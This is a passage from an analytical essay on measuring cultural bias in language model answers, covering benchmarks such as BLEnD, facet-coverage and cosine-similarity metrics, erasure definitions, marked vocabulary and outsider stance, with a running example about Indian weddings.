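AlKhamissi and colleagues sort the benchmarks by how each one defines culture. Some, including BLEnD and CulturalBench, treat it as knowledge, a body of facts and traditions that a model can recall. Others, such as NormAd, treat it as preference, meaning values that most members of a culture share. A smaller group, which also includes BLEnD, treats culture as dynamics, something people do in particular situations through talk, stories and emotion. The remaining benchmarks treat culture as bias and test for stereotypes and discrimination in a model's output. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not cover SHADES, but it would fit in this last group.

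They also describe six faults. The counts below come from their table, which lists 21 benchmarks, although their text mentions 20. The wedding examples are invented.

| Fault | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material comes from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban | 20 | The questions concern the weddings that people post about |
| A country stands for a culture | 6 | Punjab and Tamil Nadu share one right answer |
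| A few annotators speak for everyone | 16 | Five graduates in Delhi settle what Indians do |
| Moral questions become scales or yes-or-no choices | 7 | "Should parents choose the spouse?" |
| The majority's answer counts as the truth | 6 | A couple who want a registry office count as a mistake |
| The question lacks context | 4 | Nobody knows whether the guest is a cousin or a colleague |

These are one team's judgments about benchmarks it picked by hand, and some of the judgments are debatable. The table lists reliance on online platforms as a flaw in BLEnD, although BLEnD's annotators wrote their questions and answers without a search engine. It doesn't list assuming consensus as a flaw in BLEnD, even though the multiple-choice version treats the most popular answer as correct. It also doesn't list equating countries with cultures as a flaw in NormAd, which is organized by country. The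 list is therefore more useful for checking a new set of questions than for ranking the existing benchmarks.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology published between 2022 and 2024. Forty percent of the papers acknowledged covering too few cultures, and 28 percent acknowledged using categories too coarse to show variation within a group. Fourteen percent raised the concern that they had collected stereotypes as if they were knowledge, and 12 percent said their data could not keep up with change. Thirty-six percent used nationality as a proxy for culture, and many authors criticized that choice themselves.

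### "Pop", "soda" and facts taken from talk

Some researchers build cultural datasets by searching the web for statements about groups. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method "can only learn stereotypes".

Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", while other Americans say "soda", so asking for a pop gives a clue to where someone comes from. Americans have noticed this, and their belief that "Midwesterners say pop" is also a piece of culture. It is evidence about the people who hold it, many of whom have never lived in the Midwest.

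A program that collects sentences of the form "In the Midwest, people say pop" finds only beliefs that people have stated, so it misses every habit that nobody has thought worth mentioning. The sociolinguist William Labov called the features of speech that people comment on "stereotypes", and in his sense everything the program finds is a stereotype.

Labov's definition matters here because a stereotype in his sense can be true. Plenty of Midwesterners do say "pop". Zhou and colleagues soften their claim a few paragraphs later, saying that such research studies stereotypes "primarily" and the cultures only "incidentally". They add that the stereotypes can be useful because they grew out of real habits, though they may outlast those habits. Pittsburghers' reputation for being unpretentious goes back to the city's industrial working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher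 education.

The web also contains evidence that isn't talk about groups. "I left a pop in the car" shows how one person speaks, and a caterer's price list shows what wedding guests eat. Statements about groups directly record only a reputation, though they may also be true. A sentence such as "Indian grooms arrive on horseback" therefore needs checking against what grooms do before it goes into an answer key.

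BLEnD has a milder version of the same problem. One of its sample questions is "When do people from [region X] typically have dinner?", so the five locals who answer it have to generalize about their neighbours. Asking them when they had dinner yesterday would instead produce reports of their own behaviour.

### From a right answer to an explanation

In the 2026 competition, GPT-4.1 scored 84.9 percent on multiple-choice questions about Morocco and 43.4 percent on short-answer questions about Morocco, both in English. The two sets are not identical and the short-answer scoring is strict, but seeing the right answer next to three answers from other countries clearly helps a model. When a model writes an explanation, it has no such list and must first decide what to mention.

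Multiple choice also misses most of what is wrong with the poor draft. Its author could correctly answer that Hindu couples circle a fire and that some grooms ride a horse, and still write "dazzling" and "Indians are" and leave out Muslims, Christians and plastic chairs.

Worse, the test can reward answers that ignore variation within a culture. If three out of five locals say that the groom rides a horse, "it depends on the family" is marked wrong. One of the leading teams in the competition told its models to favour nationally prominent norms where regions differ, and everyday behaviour over ceremonial customs. Both instructions make sense for winning points, but the first would lead a model to describe only one kind of Indian wedding to the Norwegian, and the second doesn't help with questions about a ceremony.

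A score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. In the original BLEnD study, human reviewers judged nearly half of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. The model answered almost any question about food in West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the study's short answers are a poor basis for judging long ones.

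Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, suggest judging open answers on three separate points: whether they contain errors, how well the evidence supports them, and how plausible experts find them. They are thinking of literature. In a story by Karen Blixen, the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. The comparison may hint at her approaching death, gently make fun of her, or both. A scholar can prefer one reading and still agree that the other has good support. Similarly, the aunt and the young cousin can both be right about why people circle a banknote over a groom's head. Hershcovich and colleagues have yet to test whether experts can make these judgments reliably, and a wedding guest needs more plain facts than a reader of Blixen. But their scheme lets a grader penalize an invented detail without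 insisting on a single correct meaning.

### Writing a better set of questions

Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, proposes that evaluations start from "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" This abstract idea suggests a practical rule of tying each question to an occasion. "What is Indian culture like?" invites a list of traits, whereas somebody in Chennai could check the answer to "My colleague's sister is getting married in Chennai in May, so what should I wear?"

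The best questions are ones that people have actually asked. Graders can collect them from travel forums, from guests at Indian weddings, or from SQUARE, a corpus of questions from Reddit. Reddit's users are a narrow group, so SQUARE should not be the only source. Real questions often contain a mistake, and the set should keep some of these. For example, a model fails if it answers "Why do Indian weddings always last a week?" by explaining why they do, as if the premise were true.

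Each question needs several wordings. "What are weddings in India like?" and "What should I expect at a wedding in India?" are nearly the same question, but "Tell me about a traditional Indian wedding" limits the answer to one kind of wedding. Suppose a model mentions a horse in 70 percent of its answers to the first wording and 40 percent of its answers to the second. A 20-point difference between two models on a single wording would be weak evidence that they portray Indian weddings differently. The grader should also collect several answers to each wording, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly.

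The choice of languages matters because a model may be more accurate in one than in another, and the local language isn't always the better one. In the 2026 competition, the top short-answer team scored 72.6 percent on France in French and 64 percent in English. On Morocco it scored 32 percent in Arabic and 47.8 percent in English. For the wedding questions, English, Norwegian, Hindi and Tamil would be a sensible start. Native speakers should adapt the questions because, as Hershcovich and colleagues warn, translation can change what a question measures. Hershcovich and colleagues also recommend keeping each language's results separate until there is evidence that they are comparable.

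The last thing to vary is who is asking. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to say which audience a system is for, and explanations depend on their audience more than most kinds of text do. A grader can write four versions of the same question, three that begin with "I'm from Norway", "I'm from Nepal" or "I'm from Delhi" and one that gives no background. Several of the studies above gave the model a role instead. Myung and colleagues, for instance, told it to answer as a local. Assigning a role tests impersonation but doesn't show what the model tells different readers.

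The facts should be the same in all four versions. The amount of explanation can differ, and a shorter answer to someone from Delhi is fine because that person doesn't need to be told what a *sari* is. But if "dazzling" and the prince appear only in the answer to the Norwegian, the model is treating that reader as a tourist. The model should also not leave out disagreements when answering outsiders, for example by telling only the person from Delhi that some couples quarrel with their parents about the guest list.

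People rarely ask what weddings in their own city are like, so the member's version sounds more natural if the member has a reason to ask, such as having to explain the day to a foreign friend. Language can also confuse the comparison, because a question in Hindi suggests that the asker is Indian even if they don't say so. The set should therefore include an Indian who writes in English and a Norwegian who writes in Hindi.

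Twenty questions, each asked in three wordings and four languages by four versions of the asker, with five answers per combination, produce 4,800 answers. Changing one thing at a time from a standard version reduces this to nine versions of each question and 900 answers, which a small team could read. A few questions can still go through every combination to check, for example, whether changing the asker affects the answers more in one language than in another.

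Each question also needs reference answers written by members of the culture from different regions, religions and generations, and the grader should keep the answers that disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording such disagreements as data and asking members which ones matter. Consensus analysis, a method for survey data, can show whether members agree enough for a single answer to make sense. Each reference answer should carry a date, because customs change. Some of the questions should stay private, or the next models may train on them, as Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect happened with BLEnD.

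## Checking which topics the answer selects and which it omits

A grader who has collected several hundred answers can first check which topics they cover. The poor draft may have left out food and clothes by chance. But if 90 out of 100 answers describe the ceremony and only a handful mention food, a Norwegian who asks once will probably get a lopsided answer too.

The grader draws up a list of cultural facets, which are topics for describing a culture, such as food, ritual, manners or values. People or a model judge (a language model that labels or scores other models' answers) then mark the facets that appear in each answer. Each facet's share is its count divided by the total number of marks. Suppose that, of 100 answers about Indian weddings, 90 mention the ceremony, 60 clothing, 30 food and 20 cost. That makes 200 marks, so the shares are 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent.

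The shares mean little until the grader compares them with answers about other places or with a human baseline from members of the culture. A topic's share can also change because the model mentions other topics more or less often. If the model starts to mention photographers in 50 of the 100 answers, food's share drops from 15 to 12 percent, although as many answers mention food as before.

### Comparing one region with another

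To compare regions, Qadri and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, describe 50 cities. They used five prompts and took ten samples of each prompt per city, which gave 2,500 descriptions. Three raters read each description and marked which of nine themes it contained, such as culture, economy, history or social issues, and a theme counted if most of them marked it. The paper dates from January 2025, but the raters worked in December 2022, so the results describe a model that is now four years old.

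Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten that scored lowest were African or Asian. On the economy, seven of the top ten were African or Asian. Qadri and colleagues connect this to Western media's old habit of presenting the global north as a place of civilization and the global south as a place of development. They borrow the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase "single story" for a one-sided account that people repeat until it stands for a whole group.

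Nearly half of the 50 cities are in Africa or Asia, so about five of any ten chosen at random would be there. This makes the result for culture more striking than the one for the economy. PaLM wrote about the economy more often, and culture less often, for African cities than for European ones. Raters marked the economy in 19.96 percent of the African descriptions, more than for any other continent, but they marked culture in 21.42 percent, so PaLM did not write about African cities mainly in economic terms.

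That 21.42 percent is especially low given that one of the five prompts asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. If raters had marked every answer to that prompt as culture, it alone would have accounted for 20 of those percentage points. Either PaLM almost never mentioned culture in African cities in response to the other four prompts, or the raters did not recognize culture in some answers that were supposed to be about it. The second is possible because the instructions illustrated the theme with art, architecture, museums and language, and the sample paragraph was about Paris. A rater might not have counted a description of how families in Lagos spend a Sunday.

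For the second experiment, Qadri and colleagues used PaLM 2, a successor that Google offered to developers in 2023, to generate the 280 travel recommendations mentioned earlier. Each request named an interest, such as art, museums or a spiritual journey, and asked which city to visit, though an answer could name several.

| Region | Answers naming a city there | Most common city, as a share of the region's mentions |
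|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome, 39% |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris, 94% |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo, 49% |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London, 100% |
| North America | 21.8% | New York, 67% |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi, 68% |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech, 60% |
| West, East and Central Africa | 0% | none |

Central Asia, the Caribbean and three Pacific regions didn't appear either. London was the only Northern European city the model recommended, so a region can be well represented even when most of its cities, including Oslo, are left out. Southern Asia came up often only when the request was for something spiritual, and most of its mentions were of Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage city. A model that mentions India mainly for spiritual journeys may well write about chants and incense when asked about a wedding, though Qadri and colleagues did not test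 this.

An answer to a request for a city to visit can name only a few places, and any adviser would mention Paris more often than Kinshasa. Leaving out a region completely across seven interests is harder to excuse, especially since two of the requests were for "cultural experiences" and "authentic places".

### Comparing the answer with what residents say

A comparison between regions can't show what people in either region would have chosen to mention. One way to find out is to ask them, as Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) did in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. Their survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries asked people to write down which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important.

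In *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), van Liemt, Davani and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the answers from nine of these countries into eleven facets, plus "other". For each country, they then ran 85 prompts five times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting 425 answers per model. Newer models have since replaced all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the facets in the three models' answers.

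For each country, this produces two lists of shares, or vectors:

human share of a facet = human answers with that label / all labels on human answers

model share of a facet = model answers that mention the facet / all facet mentions in the model's answers

Of the labels from France's 510 respondents, 182 (35.7 percent) are for architecture and physical spaces. Cuisine has 73 (14.3 percent), communication and customs have 51 each (10 percent), art and performance has 48 (9.4 percent), and values, norms and beliefs has 27 (5.3 percent). The other facets and "other" share the remaining 78. A model that matched the French respondents perfectly would have the same distribution of labels.

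Van Liemt and colleagues measure the match in several ways. One is cosine similarity, which for two lists of shares runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when they have the same proportions. If h is the human share of a facet and m the model's share, and Σ means adding up over all the facets, then:

cosine similarity = Σ(h × m) / (√Σh² × √Σm²)

For GPT-4o and Claude, the match was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. The paper claims more broadly that the models present cultures with a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's phrase for outsiders' attention to what is extraordinary or easy to consume. It also claims that the models share a systematic bias, citing a correlation of about 0.97 between their errors.

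### Testing the "tourist gaze"

Both claims depend on how many labels each human answer received, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its examples show answers with up to four labels. One French respondent's answer, which listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, gestures and complaining, is labelled cuisine, fashion and communication. But under the published instructions, Gemini had to choose only the category that fitted best.

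Van Liemt and colleagues seem to have used the version that counts each person's answer towards a single facet. Multiplying France's published percentages by its 510 respondents gives whole numbers that add up to 510, and the same happens in the other eight countries. If many answers had carried two or three labels, there would be more labels than people. If so, most of what the respondent with the beret wrote was left out of the data. A manual check of 258 labelled answers found 97 percent precision, but precision measures only whether the labels given are right, not whether any are missing.

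For the models' answers, the labeller was told to record every facet mentioned. Suppose ten people each name a temple, a dish and a rule of politeness, and the labeller picks one facet per answer: the temple for six people, the dish for three and the rule for one. The human shares are then 60, 30 and 10 percent. If a model repeated those ten answers word for word, all three facets would count each time, so its shares would be 33 percent each and would look far more even than the people's.

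Answer length has a similar effect. Some respondents wrote only a word or two, such as "Accents" or "Berlin wall", while a chatbot asked for everything it knows about Germany will write paragraphs that touch on most facets. Van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models' "encyclopedic" output obscures people's priorities. But comparing long answers that have several labels with short answers that have one would produce that result regardless of how the models represent a culture.

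The human figures also fit poorly with the claim that models have a "tourist gaze". On average, 45 percent of the human labels were for architecture, 14 percent for customs and under 7 percent for values. A model that covered all eleven facets evenly would give each about 9 percent, far less than the residents gave architecture and slightly more than they gave values. By these numbers, the residents focus more on what a tourist would notice than the models do. That is probably misleading too, because the survey question mentioned artifacts first and the use of a single label may have hidden many remarks about values.

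The baseline can settle little about the Norwegian's question, as the Indian data show. The survey in India was in English, and about 70 percent of its 514 respondents were under 35. Architecture got 249 labels, cuisine got only seven, and events, the facet that includes weddings, got 23. These counts don't mean that a good account of India would spend half its length on buildings and hardly mention food. People who name a temple as the most important thing about their culture are answering a question about identity, while a wedding guest wants to know what will happen on the day.

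Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that the two questions differ and say they wanted prompts like those real users write. But only about a fifth of their prompts mention culture, and most of the others ask for a description of the country or for all the information the model has about it.

### Testing the correlation between errors

An error here is a model's share minus the human share. Because the calculation subtracts the same human list from every model's list, it can make unlike models look alike. An invented example with three facets shows how:

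| | Architecture | Customs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model A | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Model B | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Error of A | −25 | +3 | +22 |
| Error of B | −28 | +3 | +25 |

The two models rank the facets in opposite orders, and the correlation between their shares is −0.93, but the correlation between their errors is above 0.999. The human shares range from 10 to 60 percent, while the models' shares range only from 32 to 35 percent, so nearly all the variation in the errors comes from the human shares.

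Real models are not exactly even, but van Liemt and colleagues describe the output as balanced across facets. Two models with balanced output would have highly correlated errors even if their developers had trained them on entirely different text, as would one such model and a printed encyclopedia. The correlation of 0.97 shows that switching between these three models would not have brought anyone closer to this baseline, but it is weak evidence of a shared bias in how developers train models. Correlating the models' shares directly, without subtracting the baseline, would test for that bias better. The models' errors clearly differed only on events, where the correlation fell to 0.35.

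The same arithmetic affects the comparison between countries. A hypothetical model that gave all eleven facets equal shares would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the Brazilian answers and 0.50 with the Japanese ones, because the Japanese labels are more concentrated on architecture. A real model could therefore score higher for Brazil than for Japan even if it had no more information about Brazil. This may explain part of the trend for GPT-4o and Claude, but it doesn't explain why Gemini showed no trend.

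A grader can avoid most of these problems by treating people and models alike. For the wedding question, the grader would ask Indians from several regions and religions to write about 150 words on what they would tell a foreign colleague before a wedding, and ask the model for the same. The grader should label both sets of answers by the same rule, allowing several facets per answer, and report the percentage of answers that mention each facet as well as the shares. Comparing two random halves of the Indian answers shows how large a difference chance alone produces. An even list is also a useful control, because a model that matches people no better than the even list does has not matched their priorities.

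### Which country comes up when nobody names one

The Norwegian's question names India, but many people ask about weddings, food or manners in general. The model then has to choose its own examples, and it can leave out whole countries. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and translated them into 23 other languages, for a total of 31,680. They told eight models to answer briefly and to choose a place themselves. Another model identified the countries in each answer, with 98 percent accuracy in a manual check of 264 items.

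Most answers were about a country where the question's language is official, with proportions ranging from 43 percent for Cohere's Command R to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini. Among the other countries, Japan was the most common for five models and the United States for two, and Japan and the United States tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In English, the models mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 answers, more often than the United States and over four times as often as India. In Hindi, about 70 percent of the answers were about India. The ranking also varied by topic, with the United States first on geography and the economy and Japan falling to third or fourth on politics and history.

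Answers mentioned more countries in languages with more text on the web. Across the 24 languages, the number of countries mentioned had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl. Answers to questions in Assamese were nearly always about India, and answers to questions in Sundanese were nearly always about Indonesia. The asker may want this, so a narrow range is not necessarily a fault.

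Earlier research mostly found that models lean towards the West, and some newer work still does. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* reports that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, defaulted overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures when the prompt left the culture open. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), the metaphors that models wrote with no culture specified were closer to the American versions for time, death and freedom, though not for every concept. The results may be compatible, because a model that has to name a place may choose one with a well-known, distinctive culture, such as Japan, while a model that can leave the place unstated may describe American life without saying so. No one has yet tested both kinds of prompt on the same questions and models.

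Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which the preference appears, using English questions and smaller open models. They measured how evenly mentions were spread across countries with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every mention goes to one country and 1 if all countries get the same number. In seven of eight pairs, the finished chat model scored lower than its base model. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 0.79 to 0.65, even though the number of countries it mentioned rose from 117 to 174. Training had added many rarely mentioned countries but concentrated most mentions in a few, above all the United States and Japan.

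The Olmo models can be compared at intermediate stages of training. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 as a base model, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 at the end of training. The 32B version fell from 0.77 to 0.65, then rose to 0.71. Most of the narrowing came with supervised fine-tuning, as it did in the reasoning model that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to choose a place, so some of the difference may reflect how they handled the task. Still, a developer should look first at the fine-tuning examples, and checking which countries appear in them takes fairly little work.

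### When an omission counts as erasure

Every short answer omits something. Even the better reply about weddings leaves out Christians, clothes and cost. Qadri and colleagues describe two forms of erasure, omitting a culture and reducing it to a shallow caricature, but a grader reading a 300-word answer still needs to know which omissions matter.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that existing definitions are either too broad to measure or too closely tied to one setting. Their own has six parts, which a grader has to fill in for each case. Here it is for an answer that describes only Hindu weddings:

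| Part | What the grader specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may be missing | Indian Muslims' weddings |
| Object of analysis | Where to look | The model's answer to the Norwegian |
| Background conditions | The harmful pattern that the answer might repeat | Accounts that treat India as if it were entirely Hindu |
| Base knowledge | What the answer should draw on | Writing about Indian weddings, including in Urdu and Tamil |
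| Alternative | A better answer | One that also mentions the marriage contract |
| De-emphasis | How the answer falls short of the alternative | It never mentions Muslims |

On this definition, leaving out Muslims can be erasure, but leaving out the photographers is not unless someone can point to a harmful pattern that their absence continues. An answer can also erase a group it mentions, if wording or added detail pushes the group into the background. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where a better version would say that police officers shot and killed him. A single answer can establish erasure, though many patterns only become visible across hundreds of answers.

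The most useful requirement is that the grader state an alternative, because the grader then has to write the better answer and fit it into the same space. If adding a sentence about Muslim weddings means dropping the advice on clothes, the grader has to defend that choice. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure and found that few stated an alternative. They infer from how Qadri and colleagues measured erasure that the implied ideal was an equal amount of cultural information about every country.

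Equal coverage is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't obviously right. A model could achieve it by writing equally little about culture everywhere. An account of Mogadishu that gave museums as much space as an account of Rome does might also have to leave out the civil war, which the city's residents would consider important. Van Liemt and colleagues instead use the residents' own priorities as the ideal, and a wedding guest's needs would suggest a third. Using population as the standard raises similar questions. Schwöbel and colleagues' 2023 measure compares how often a model completes "I am from" with a country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues criticize the measure because its creators don't explain why the two should match.

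The definition also leaves the grader to decide which background conditions count. One Indian reader may think that an answer mostly about Hindu weddings reflects the population, while another may see it as one more description of India that leaves out Muslims. Filling in the six parts shows them where they disagree, but not who is right. Dividing the words by population wouldn't settle the disagreement either. In a 300-word answer, Indian Muslims would get about 42 words, and a community that makes up 2 percent of the country would get six, which is too few to describe a wedding.

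## Checking whether the answer makes a culture sound strange

An answer can cover sensible topics and still exoticize them. The poor draft was right to mention how the groom arrives, since a guest will see it, but "like a prince" made the arrival sound exotic. Researchers can measure two signs of this. Markedness means treating one group as the unlabeled default and others as special cases that need a label, and it shows in a text's vocabulary. Stance is whether a text is written from the viewpoint of someone inside the culture or of an outside observer.

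The draft's "dazzling riot of colour" has both signs, because few people describe an ordinary wedding at home that way and it sounds like an onlooker's phrase. Neither sign proves that an answer makes a culture sound strange, since a fair explanation for a Norwegian also contains unfamiliar words and may reasonably be written from an outsider's point of view.

### Words that set a group apart

The idea of markedness comes from grammar. English marks the plural "weddings" with an -s and leaves the singular unmarked. Linguists later extended the idea to social groups, noting for example that American texts often mention the race of people who aren't white but seldom mention that someone is white. A magazine that runs one article on "wedding food" and another on "Indian wedding food" follows the same pattern, as if the food in the first article belonged to no culture.

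In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions by imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for marked vocabulary in the descriptions. GPT-4 gave one Asian woman almond-shaped eyes that held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry", and one white man pale skin that reddened if he was careless with sunscreen. Nothing in the woman's description is an insult, so a search for hostile words would not flag it.

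Ready-made lists of stereotypes worked badly too. The models' descriptions contained more words from one list than descriptions people wrote from the same prompt, but the models used only the words that sound harmless, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 even used more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people when describing white characters than when describing Black characters. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that finds the distinctive words in the texts themselves.

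### How to find the distinctive words

Comparing raw frequencies gives too much weight to rare words. If "resplendent" appears three times in the answers about India and never in those about Norway, the ratio is infinite, though three uses could easily be chance. The usual remedy is a log-odds ratio with a prior, which means the grader adds the word's count in a larger background text to both counts before comparing them.

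Let a be the word's count in the answers about India, b its count in those about Norway and p its count in the background. A, B and P are the total numbers of words in each. Then:

odds for India = (a + p) / (A + P − a − p)

odds for Norway = (b + p) / (B + P − b − p)

z = ln(odds for India / odds for Norway) / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

The bottom line of the last fraction is large when the counts are small, which pulls the score of a rare word towards zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grader has 10,000 words of answers about each country and a background of 20,000 words about weddings elsewhere:

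| Word | India | Norway | Background | Ratio of the odds | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vibrant" | 30 | 5 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.83 |
| "resplendent" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.24 |

Cheng and colleagues count a word as distinctive if z is above 1.96, so "vibrant" passes but "resplendent" doesn't, even though its ratio is higher. The score also depends on the background. If the background were a tenth of the size and contained "vibrant" twice, the word's z would be about 3.6, so a grader should use the same background for every comparison. With thousands of words to test, a few will also pass by chance.

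The scores also depend on which cultures are compared. If India is compared only with Norway, "heat" might score high just because India is warmer. Cheng and colleagues kept only the words that distinguished Asian women from both white people and men. A grader could similarly keep only the words that distinguish India from both Norway and Brazil.

Even then, the top of the list will probably include *sari* and *mandap*, the canopy under which many Hindu couples marry. A good answer needs such words, so the grader has to separate the names of things from the writer's reactions to them. Research on restaurant reviews suggests a way to do this.

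*Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews* (Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky, 2023) examines the adjectives used to describe restaurants' food, staff and premises in 2.1 million Yelp reviews. The program used the grammar of each sentence, so it counted "the restaurant was stinky" but ignored "stinky tofu", the name of a Chinese dish. The analysis controlled for price, star rating and neighbourhood. Reviewers were more likely to use words such as "authentic" and "traditional" about immigrant cuisines than about American ones. They described Asian and Latin American food, but not European food, as more exotic than American food. Among the immigrant cuisines, "authentic" had a z-score of 51.1 for Latin American restaurants and 42.8 for Asian ones, while "homemade" was typical of European ones, with a z-score of 17.5.

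Calling food "authentic" is usually a compliment, but it also places the food outside the mainstream. Reviews of Asian restaurants contained more of this language in areas with fewer Asian residents, and reviews of Latin American restaurants contained more of it in areas with fewer Hispanic residents. Luo and colleagues think this may mean that outsiders write much of it, though they had no data on the reviewers' backgrounds. They found similar differences in 58,000 reviews written by GPT-3.5.

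*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used markers that are even easier to count. GPT-4 and two small open models finished sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", covering eight topics and 110 countries and regions. The study counted answers that contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, and answers that added an explanation in parentheses, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)". On clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's answers about African-Islamic countries and much of Asia contained "traditional" or the culture's name. That figure overstates the use of "traditional", because answers that only repeated the nationality also counted.

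The prompt didn't specify a reader, so the parentheses show the model's default audience. They were rare for English-speaking and Western European countries, but also for East Asian ones, which fits poorly with a simple division between the West and everyone else. The parentheses aren't always a fault, since explaining harira would help a Norwegian who has never heard of it.

### Marked details in stories and pictures

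Models also use marked vocabulary when nobody has asked about a culture. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write 292,500 short stories about people from 195 countries in the same 50 situations, such as a software developer mentoring a new employee. They compared the stories about countries in the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, with the rest. Phrases such as "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were typical of the stories about developing countries, while "final exam" and "coffee breaks" were typical of the others. Mango trees do grow in many of the developing countries, but people there also sit exams and drink coffee at work, which the stories about them mention less often.

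The same team examined 500,000 older stories, written by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, in which the prompts specified an American character. Some prompts gave the American a stronger role, such as a doctor treating a patient. Characters with a foreign nationality had the weaker role in 8,919 stories and the stronger one in 145, a ratio of 61.5 to one. Much of that ratio comes from the prompts, which had already made the stronger character American. A foreign nationality could appear in that role only as an addition, as with an American of Italian descent.

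The newer stories are a fairer test because every country was given the stronger role. Only 172 of them gave the weaker character a different nationality, but 21 of those came from prompts about the United States. The Netherlands was next, with six. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mentioning the United States makes the harm worse. The figures support this, but 21 stories from one small model are weak evidence. They also argue that the change of model made little difference, because the rate for American prompts was 1.8 percent in the older stories and 1.4 percent in the newer ones. However, half of the older stories came from prompts without a stronger and a weaker character. Leaving those out doubles the older rate to about 3.6 percent.

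Models can make even a particular object look more typical of its culture. In *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models described museum objects from photographs and catalogue data, and an image generator redrew each object from the description alone. Another model then guessed the culture from the picture. It was right for 52 percent of the original photographs and 55 to 59 percent of the redrawn objects, although for three of the five models the increase could be due to chance. Descriptions by museum staff, which existed for 230 of the objects, produced no increase. They were also specific enough to identify one particular object in 33 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 13 percent for the models' descriptions. Museum staff had an advantage because they write from detailed records.

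Image generators exoticize more openly. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion dressed people from 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania in much the same way whatever they were doing. For example, it showed Egyptians cooking in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. On a scale from 0 to 1, pictures of these people at everyday activities had an average similarity of 0.74 to the baseline pictures, compared with 0.40 for Americans, Britons and Australians. Some of the exoticism arises before the image is generated, because commercial systems often rewrite the user's prompt first. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three systems, naming the United States changed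 the rewritten prompt less than naming any other country studied. The rewriting stereotyped rich countries too, adding "snow" to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics. When the team gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two other image models, kangaroos were typical of the images of Australia only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal, but the image models produced *bindis* and curry even from the original prompts.

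### Who seems to be speaking

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, tested stance by having models write interviews. Each prompt cast the model as a reporter covering the culture of one of ten countries and asked for the full script of an interview with a local person. The 400 prompts for each country used four wordings and varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. None specified where the reporter came from, so the model had to choose, usually without stating it, whether the reporter and the interviewee shared a culture.

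In the examples that Wan and colleagues give, the reporter asks Americans about personal choices and changing values, as one member of a society might ask another. People in China and Pakistan get questions about their traditions and how these survive in modern life. OpenAI's o4-mini acted as the model judge and decided whether the reporter's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. These are the percentages of scripts with an outsider's stance:

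| Model | United States | India | Papua New Guinea | Mean of all nine other countries | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 20.6% | 85.0% | 57.1% | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 58.2% | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 18.9% | 86.6% | 53.3% | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 60.2% | 39.2 |
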